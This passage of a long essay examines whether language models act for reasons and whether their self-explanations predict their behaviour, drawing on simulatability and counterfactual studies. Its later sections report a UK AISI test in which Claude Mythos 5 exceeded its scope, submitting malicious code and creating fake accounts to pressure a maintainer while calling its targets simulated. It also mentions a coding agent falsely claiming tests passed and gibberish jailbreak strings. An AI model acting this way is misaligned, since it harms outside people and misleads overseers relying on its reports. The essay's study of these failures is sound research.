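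They run the model on a set of inputs, which they call possible worlds, and record the neuron's value on each. A proposition such as "the review is positive" is the set of inputs of which it is true. They then weight each input by the exponential of the neuron's value and calculate how far this shifts the probability of the proposition:

strength = ½ × log(odds after weighting ÷ odds before)

Suppose there are four equally likely reviews, two positive and two negative, and a neuron has the value 1 on the positive ones and 0 on the negative ones. Before weighting, the probability of a positive review is 50%, so the odds are 1. Weighting raises the probability to 2e ÷ (2e + 2), or 73%, and the odds to e, about 2.72. The strength is half the logarithm of e, or 0.5. The same neuron counts against "the review is negative" with strength −0.5. An advantage of the method is that one neuron can count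 in favour of several propositions at once, as neurons in real networks often seem to do.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested it on a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. Using 1,024 sentences from film reviews, they identified the neurons that most strongly supported a positive verdict and those that most strongly supported a negative one. The model then classified 500 other sentences with 91.2% accuracy. In the last layer, they pushed the values of the five neurons that most strongly supported the model's correct verdict far in the opposite direction, and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. This changed 97.9% of the correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6% of the correct "negative" ones.

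These neurons clearly help produce the verdict, but it is less clear that they are the model's reasons for it. Neurons in the last layer act just before the model scores its next token, so they may encode the verdict itself rather than the considerations behind it. The definition is also very broad, since by the same formula the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a strong reason to believe that the room is hot, yet a thermometer has no reasons. A high strength shows that a state is good evidence for someone who can read it. For the model to have that reason, something in the model must also use the state as evidence.

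### The case against reasons in models

Sceptics deny that a model has reasons that its text could report. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), they argue in part that current systems act merely in accordance with reasons and never for them. A calculator, for example, acts in accordance with the rules of arithmetic, although the rules do not guide it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that probabilities learned from data fully characterise what a model does, and that its text has only derived meaning, as a road sign has meaning only because people read it. On this view, reasons do not guide the outputs, and the outputs are not anyone's commitments. Keshet is surely right that a random draw is not a choice. But the argument about probabilities is close to the causal exclusion argument and fails for similar reasons, since a full account of the probabilities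 does not settle what they depend on. The point about derived meaning applies more clearly to the printed explanation than to the internal states, since nobody assigned a meaning to the states from which a probe can read an Othello board.

Shkolnikov argues that when a model deceives someone after being told to pursue a goal, its instructions and training already explain the behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence that the model has an objective of its own. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that avoids this problem. It is a real problem for anyone trying to show that models have their own objectives, but acting for a reason doesn't require having one. A clerk who follows a bank's rule and refuses a loan because of a missed payment is acting for that reason, even though the clerk didn't choose the rule.

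The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models do not think at all:

- If language models think, they are rational.
- If language models think, they are not rational.
- So language models do not think.

Being rational here means that in most of one's inferences, the premises support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the second claim by saying that a model's premises would always be about patterns of words. Concluding that Paris is in France because "France" often follows "Paris is in" confuses facts about words with facts about places. They defend the first claim by saying that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to assume that it doesn't think than that it thinks wildly irrationally.

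Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the first claim. They argue that a teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's work still takes the student to have made an inference. Making inferences is thinking, so an irrational model would still be thinking. The Othello results cast doubt on Stoljar and Zhang's second claim, because that model's internal states carry information about a board and not only about which moves tend to follow one another in the lists.

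Gottlieb and colleagues then offer their own argument, on which models could have thoughts but not reasons. They distinguish inference from association. Someone who hears "salt" and thinks of "pepper" has moved from one thought to another without having a reason for the second. If all of a model's transitions are associative in this way, the thought of a missed payment might prompt the thought of a refusal, but the missed payment would never be the model's reason for refusing.

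Their way of telling the two apart is to see what can change a transition. Someone who eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomits may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Learning that the dish contained poison, and that the fish was not to blame, does not help. Two kinds of training do. Extinction presents one thing repeatedly without the other, as when a bell rings many times with no food and a dog stops salivating. Counterconditioning attaches a new positive or negative value, as a shock collar does when a dog tries to leave the yard. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

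- A1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental transition, and rational intervention cannot, the transition is probably associative.
- A2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental transitions, and rational intervention cannot.
- So a language model's mental transitions are probably associative.

The conclusion is conditional because Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states. They support A2 by considering four ways of changing what a model does.

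The first way to change a model's behaviour is to continue training it on text. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it were then trained on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the habit would fade. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as extinction. The second way is to train the model on human ratings, which they class as counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. The third way is to adjust a setting such as the temperature, but that affects every transition alike. They compare it to an electrode that makes someone think of food during arithmetic, which shows nothing about how the person was thinking before. The fourth way is to talk to the model, which they regard as the hardest case.

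Some of the earlier classifications are already doubtful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. A bare association between "Pangolin" and "German" should make the model produce the word "German", but not answer questions about other things in German. An associationist could add further links from the word to the language, but the result looks more like learning a fact from being told it than like extinction.

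### Whether telling a model something gives it a reason

Gottlieb and colleagues grant that if a model treats Baltimore as the capital of Texas, a user's message saying "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a normative reason for the model to change its answer. They also grant that learning from a conversation does not look much like conditioning. For example, when a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, as if it had found the rule y = 2x + 1.

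Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the message can be a motivating reason. Following Davidson, they hold that a motivating reason is a psychological state, here the belief that Baltimore is not in Texas. Beliefs are standing states, which a model would plausibly store in its weights. But the weights do not change during a conversation, so the model cannot acquire the belief, and the message cannot motivate the model. Some philosophers say instead that the reason is the proposition or the fact itself. They answer that nobody can act for a fact without at least believing it, so this view faces the same difficulty.

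The weak step is the assumption that every belief must be in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish dispositional beliefs, which the weights would store, from occurrent beliefs, which would exist in the internal states while the model processes an input. A message changes those internal states immediately. The change does not carry over to a new conversation, but people also forget things they have acted on. A clerk might approve a loan after hearing that the missed payment was the bank's error, then forget the conversation by the next morning. The clerk still approved the loan for that reason, because Davidson's causal condition does not require the belief to last.

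The argument also has a logical gap. According to A2, *only* extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions. If a message directly changes a transition by any other means, A2 is false, whether or not the change was rational. To defend A2, Gottlieb and colleagues would have to maintain that a conversation changes no transitions at all. They do call it "a bit forced" to speak of change while the weights stay fixed. But by their own account, changing a transition means breaking the tendency to move from one state to another. The message about Baltimore can do that for the rest of the conversation, whereas the news about the poison could not stop the smell of lutefisk from making the person feel sick.

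Their more cautious fallback is that a suitable reply to a message does not prove that the model made an inference, because a rich enough set of associations might produce the same reply. They argue that a shift of the model's attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it. But they set out to discover whether the model makes inferences, so on this view conversations add no evidence on that question.

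That goes too far, because some conversations are better evidence than others. Suppose a user writes, "The missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. That missed payment is not his." The message uses the words "missed payment" twice but makes them irrelevant to the applicant. It should make refusal more likely if the model simply associates those words with refusal, and less likely if the model reasons from the applicant's own record. The test would be harder to pass by association if it used corrections that are unlikely to appear in any training text. A model that passed many such tests would have met a modest version of Davidson's condition, in which a consideration changes the action because of what it implies. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current reasoning models already show weak responsiveness to reasons. In the literature on free will,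 this is a low standard, which requires only that some sufficient reason to act otherwise would have led the agent to do so.

Models also change their behaviour in response to things that give them no reason to change it. Marks and colleagues describe near-gibberish strings that Zou and colleagues found by automated search. Adding one to a harmful request could make a model comply, though no reading of the string gives a reason to comply. If the model then explained its compliance by citing a consideration, the explanation would be false, and the string would be a merely explanatory reason, like the clerk's tiredness. Since a model may respond to reasons in only some kinds of case, its responsiveness has to be shown for each decision.

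### Whose reasons they would be

Gottlieb and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that an inference somewhere in a network might not be an inference by the thing that a user talks to. Similarly, a person's visual system, rather than the person, infers the shape of the world from ambiguous light.

In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Harriet Smith refuses Robert Martin's proposal because Emma has led her to think he is beneath her. Austen may have written the refusal because the plot needed Harriet to stay unmarried. Both explanations can be true, because a character's reasons are not the novelist's. Shanahan has helped to develop the view that a chat assistant is a role that the network plays. On this view, when any assistant says "I" and gives a reason, we can ask whether the reason belongs to the role or to the network.

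According to Marks and colleagues, a network that learns to continue stories must predict what characters will do. In one of their examples, an early version of a Claude model wrote that David gave Linda a lukewarm reference because he wanted the same job. That motive belongs to David rather than to the network. They argue that later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

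Models' internal states provide some evidence of this. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that the Assistant is at one end of a direction in these states, close to helpful professional characters, and that the direction exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. This finding comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which mapped 275 roles, including an editor and a jester, in three openly available models.

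On this view, when a model explains itself, the network may write the reason such a character would give, regardless of what produced the answer. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending-machine business that offered to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Another, asked about human appetites, referred to "our ancestors". These statements fit a human character but are false of the system that produced them, and a stated reason could be false in the same way.

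Some writers therefore treat all of a model's text as describing a process that the network simulates, which need not resemble the network's own computation. On this view, even step-by-step reasoning shows only how the simulated character appears to think. One reply is that models solve some problems only after writing out the steps, and still solve them when someone paraphrases those steps. In such cases, the text is part of how the network reaches the answer, even if it portrays a character's thinking.

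Researchers can test how much of a model's decision comes from the character it plays. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models in story worlds made from books and scripts, and compared each decision a model made in character with what the same model did without the role. In three out of four decisions, the model's default choice was already consistent with the role. Where the default and the role differed, the default was more cautious. If a reckless smuggler in such a story hesitates and says that he has grown wiser, the model's own caution may be the better explanation.

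*Story Imprinting* (2026) found influence in the other direction, from fictional characters to the Assistant. The researchers trained models on stories in which one type of character mentioned bees when told not to do something, while a rival type mentioned crows. The Assistant tended to pick up the habit of the characters who most resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones. When a prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. An Assistant that mentions bees because of this training has no motivating reason to do so, and any reason it gives is likely a confabulation.

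Philosophers disagree about whether the character is more than an appearance. Jonathan Birch argues that it is an illusion, since one step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only the written record connecting them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) replies that the character exists in the conversation, as a pattern that different machines can continue. It argues from Dennett's principles that this pattern plausibly has beliefs and desires.

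Keeling and Street compare the assistant to a character in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen. We can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen, but we can predict it just as well from Roberta's own beliefs and wishes, which also account for what she does when she steps out of the role, so we don't need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own. Keeling and Street argue that an assistant is different because there is no player behind it. Outside the chat format, a trained model shows few signs of stable goals. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file.

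However, Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a harmless problem about dice and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its assistant training, the same model was usually close to even across many versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences, or something like them, affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The caution that Zhang and colleagues found across different roles resembles what Keeling and Street call spillover, as when the queen shares Roberta's sense of humour. Spillover in the game suggests a player behind the character, but in a model there may be another character, the Assistant, behind the role, and neither experiment rules that out.

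In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes an intermediate position. He describes what users talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If he is right, a user who opens a new chat to ask why the assistant refused a loan yesterday is asking a different quasi-agent, which can at best explain a decision that another one made.

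Some self-explanations depend on these disputes much more than others. "I refused because the file shows a missed payment" is a claim about what the refusal depended on, and reruns can test it regardless of whether the reason belongs to a network, a character or a conversation. "I refused because I care about the bank's customers" attributes a lasting concern to the speaker. To test this, someone would first have to decide what "I" refers to, and then look for the same concern in other conversations and roles.

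## What it takes for text to describe a model's behaviour

A language model's text about itself could correctly describe what the model does even if the sceptics are right that language models never act for reasons. In the same way, "it approves everyone with a good postcode" describes what the loan program does.

### A record and a description

The transcript of a conversation is a record of one run. If it contains the sentence "I can't approve this loan", then the model wrote that sentence, and we can establish this without a theory of meaning. But the transcript is evidence only of what the model wrote. A coding agent may write "I ran the tests and they all passed" when the log of its commands shows that it ran no tests.

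A description of behaviour also covers runs that have not taken place. "I refused because of the missed payment" implies that the model would refuse less often if the payment had been on time, but the transcript contains no such run. Many descriptions fit any one transcript. If the loan program refuses an applicant with a low income and a bad postcode, that could mean that it refuses everyone with a bad postcode, everyone with a low income, or everyone. Only the first description is true, but we would have to test the program on more applicants to find that out.

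### Whether a model's text means anything

If a model's sentences have no meaning, they cannot describe anything, correctly or incorrectly. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend that view with two premises:

- Text has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had intentions of a certain kind.
- Language models cannot have intentions of that kind.

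Hattangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally assume she means that kind of bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention settled the meaning even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

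They argue that the same is true of pronouns, of words such as "tall" and, in the end, of all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and about a car in Britain. The intention can be unconscious, as long as a thought with the right content explains why she spoke.

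They give several reasons to deny that models have even implicit intentions. The step that splits text into tokens ignores which pieces carry meaning, and it gives "bat" the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training rewards only predicting tokens. The same design can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks the data as language.

The best-known reply appeals to public language. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) describe Lucy, who first learns of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. The name "Peano" refers to him when she uses it because she picked it up from people who use it for him. The words in a model's training text have the same histories of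 use, so on this view the model's words refer too.

Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. A speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They think such an intention can amount to little more than belonging to a community of speakers, and they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that an intention this minimal could not determine which of the two kinds of bat the word refers to.

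A model's internal state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The model starts from the same list of numbers for the word in every text, but its layers then revise that list using the surrounding tokens. The resulting state distinguishes the two meanings, which weakens Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model's encoding cannot do so. Whether such a state could count as an implicit intention is open to dispute.

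For describing behaviour, the dispute over whether a model can assert anything matters less than it seems. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. Anyone who reads "82 kg" on a bathroom scale in the usual way can learn their weight, even though the scale intends nothing. Likewise, a tester can take "I refuse applicants with missed payments" in its ordinary English sense and run the model on applicants with and without missed payments to see whether the results match the sentence, whatever the model intended. If the objection is right, the model has asserted nothing and so cannot have lied, but the sentence can still be useful to readers.

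A tester has to choose one reading of an ambiguous statement before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards can make almost any vague statement look accurate. For example, "I refused because of his record" could refer to a payment record or a criminal record, and there may be no intention behind the sentence that settles which.

### Validity as predictive value

A description of behaviour is valid, in a sense that researchers can measure, to the extent that reading it helps someone predict what the model will do with other inputs. The research literature calls this simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test it as follows:

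1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a similar question, perhaps about a patient who differs only in age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the original answer. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

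They turn the results into a score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them. The gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27. A rise from 90% to 98% is also a gain of 0.08, but it gives an NSG of 0.8 because it removes most of the remaining mistakes. NSG is 1 if the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 if they make no difference to accuracy, and negative if they reduce it. For example, a fall from 70% to 64% gives an NSG of −0.2.

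Mayne and colleagues call NSG a measure of faithfulness, but it measures predictive value, which an explanation can have without being grounded. On the original loan program, explainer C, which always prints "postcode", would help a predictor as much as explainer B does. Someone would have to swap the weights before NSG revealed that C's explanation is ungrounded.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

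Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of facts about patients, employees, bank customers or people in a census. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Every question has two possible answers. For the tables, the two questions in a pair differ in at most two facts, and both come from the real data, which avoids medically impossible patients. Five smaller or cheaper models acted as predictors.

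Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The result held when the researchers changed the set of predictors or used the models' reasoning in place of their explanations for users. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

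The models sometimes answer the same question differently, so no explanation could have brought the score to 100%. Mayne and colleagues ran two of them repeatedly to see how well a predictor would do if it knew each model's most likely answer to every question. This maximum score was 77.8% for the Qwen model with 32 billion weights, compared with a measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for the Gemma model with 27 billion, compared with 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between the measured scores and 100%.

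NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not detectably improve prediction, or made it worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

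In one such case, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. A model that followed the stated principle would continue again, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. A rule of sparing the women predicts both choices.

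Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could result from random sampling. That is less likely here because Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation of the same dilemma and also failed to follow it. Across the datasets, however, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models mainly conceal social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often highly misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seem to have had more trouble explaining how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

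### How much of the help comes from the model itself

An explanation could improve predictions of a model's behaviour simply because it is sensible. Any competent model given a patient's details and the answer "heart disease" can write a plausible account of why someone would reach that answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

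| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's privileged access to its internal states, a conclusion that needs separate tests. Explanations from other models, which lack that access, still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another model could have supplied most of what makes the self-explanations useful.

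*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for reading comprehension. GPT-5-mini had to predict a small model's answer to a second question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the share of exactly right predictions by only about 3 to 4.5 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. A Llama model's reasoning still improved predictions of other models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama's own, so the reasoning mostly helped the predictor understand the passage, which all the models had read.

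### Evidence from surprising behaviour

The heart disease questions contain a short list of facts, and most models use them in roughly the way a doctor would expect. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that is harder to predict. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. A Claude model read the responses and picked out behaviour that seemed odd. It then made different edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15 for each behaviour, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

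In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain code containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

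Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. Renaming only "max" or only "min" prevented most of the errors. Removing all the surrounding code made little difference, and adding a code comment explaining what the two numbers did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. Gemma often did the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in its summary. "The names max and min misled it" is a good description of this behaviour because it predicted the result of an edit that nobody had yet made.

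Karvonen and colleagues built a prediction test from thousands of such experiments. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis that the investigating model had selected for testing.

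They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. None of the predictors did better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. (Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.)

A model can give a plausible reason that doesn't predict its behaviour. A user asked the Qwen model with 8 billion weights to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given this request, the model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the cartoon's popularity. The model chose the cartoon in all 30 responses when it was at the top of the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. Popularity may have played some part, but a reader who relied on that explanation would have expected the order of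 the list not to matter.

### Tools that read internal states

If a model's own account is no help, a reader might hope to do better by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for this:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description, in ordinary words, of the internal state at a given token.
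- A sparse autoencoder breaks an internal state down into a short list of features, each with a label.

The predictor could use a tool up to five times before judging each claim. The researchers scored it by the probability that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

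The tools' outputs usually mention both the feature of the prompt that matters and the behaviour it leads to, but hardly ever connect the two. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause in three. In one case, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the autoencoder's descriptions at that point, which were about famous streamers, led the predictor to the wrong conclusion.

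These tools did better in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and asked an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out because it appears in the internal states but nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much natural-language autoencoders add for suggesting possible causes of a model's behaviour. In four published cases, researchers had used one to find out why a model behaved oddly, for example by answering an English prompt in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues had two older Claude models guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The difficulty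 is telling which guess is right, and an experiment on the prompt does that directly.

Internal states may still contain information about causes. The predictors could read those states but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment they were meant to predict.

### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Mayne and colleagues to the tasks. One study used structured tables, and the other examined unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. This explanation fits better than the choice of models or the strength of the predictors, neither of which is likely to be the whole reason. Both studies included Qwen 3 models, and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit even for a Gemma model smaller than one of the predictors that Mayne and colleagues used.

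The tasks differ in how much an explanation has to mention. A patient in the heart disease data has about ten recorded facts, so an explanation that covers the three or four most important ones will be relevant to most of the possible changes. A long prompt has hundreds of features that might matter, and an explanation that doesn't mention variable names or the order of a list won't help a predictor when those are edited.

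The selection of cases probably matters even more. Mayne and colleagues took whatever cases their datasets contained, and most of the benefit they found came from explanations that another model could have written. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that another model found surprising, which removes the cases where a sensible guess is enough. If models mostly explain themselves by giving the reasons that would normally lead to such an answer, their explanations should help with typical behaviour and fail with odd behaviour, which is what the two studies found. Measuring NSG on the tables separately for answers that other models would not have given would test this directly. If this account is right, NSG should be much lower for those answers.

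This result is a problem for people who rely on self-explanations, because they mostly need them when a model does something unexpected, and that is where the evidence that self-explanations help is weakest.

### Whether models know where their decisions change

A bank customer whose application is rejected may ask what would have to change for it to succeed. If the model that rejected it outputs "With an income of £30,000 I would have approved it", that statement describes the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that lead to different answers. Unlike most self-explanations, this statement is precise enough to check with a single new input.

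In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne summarises a 2025 experiment that checked statements of this kind for seven models. The researchers built three small datasets and ran each model on every case in them, so they knew where its answers changed. Suppose a model rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would rate him as at low risk at 110 or below. If the model says it would have rated him as low risk at 80, that is true but gives little information about where its answer changes. If it says the same of 130, that is false. A doctor needs the model to say 110, because that is the highest reading at which it would rate him as low risk.

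When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the answer. The most advanced models did only slightly better than weaker ones. In their reasoning, the models did not try to work out how they would respond to the altered case, and telling them to do so made almost no difference.

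Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. In one task the models judged whether a film review was positive, and in the other they judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits stayed close to the original text.

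The two results are compatible, because an edit can be close to the original without being the smallest one that works. Kalyvas and colleagues did not search for the smallest edit, which would be very hard to find in ordinary prose. Their task is also easier to do without self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review will reverse almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed by knowing English. A model has to know something about itself in particular to name the exact blood pressure at which its own verdict changes.

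In one version of the task, the models first had to identify the words that had led to their answer and then edit those words. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations were therefore less accurate even though they looked more like human ones.

### General statements about conduct

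Models also make general statements about their conduct, such as "I don't act against people outside the task". An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how much a model's actions can differ from what a reader would expect from its text.

In July 2026 UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to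 a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They observed what the model did and asked it directly about the limits of its task. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies.

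"This would harm real people" is a statement about the world, not about the model, and it may well have been correct. It would be a mistake to read it as a description of the model's conduct, because that assumes a system that recognises a harm will avoid causing it. That assumption is often reasonable for a person, but for Mythos 5 in these tests it would have led to the wrong prediction much of the time.

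The model's reasoning during the attacks differed from its answers to direct questions. It often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications for this invalid. Perhaps the model represented the situation differently while working on the task, since a direct question is a different input and produces different internal states. Or it may have been going to attack anyway, and the claim about a simulation was only a justification. In either case, its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misbehaviour even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

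A false general statement can also easily survive a short test. If Mythos 5 oversteps in 9 out of 43 runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in five runs is (34/43)^5, or 31%. In 20 runs it falls to about 1%. Rarer violations take many more runs to find. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without an incident, and testers would need about 300 clean runs before they could consider a rate that high unlikely.

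The sentence "In hacking tests with internet access, I exceed the permitted scope in about a fifth of runs" would have accurately described those 43 runs. It specifies a range of inputs and a frequency, so further runs could confirm or refute it. But a model has little to base such a sentence on. A person who says they rarely lose their temper can think back over the past year, whereas a model normally starts each run with no memory of the others. Unless its input includes a record of them, any general statement it makes about its conduct has to come from whatever training left in its weights.

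## What makes a statement a report of an internal state

A report of an internal state has to be both accurate and grounded, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Explainer C's answer, "postcode", is accurate for the original loan program but not grounded, because C would print the same word whatever decided the loan.

### Proposed conditions

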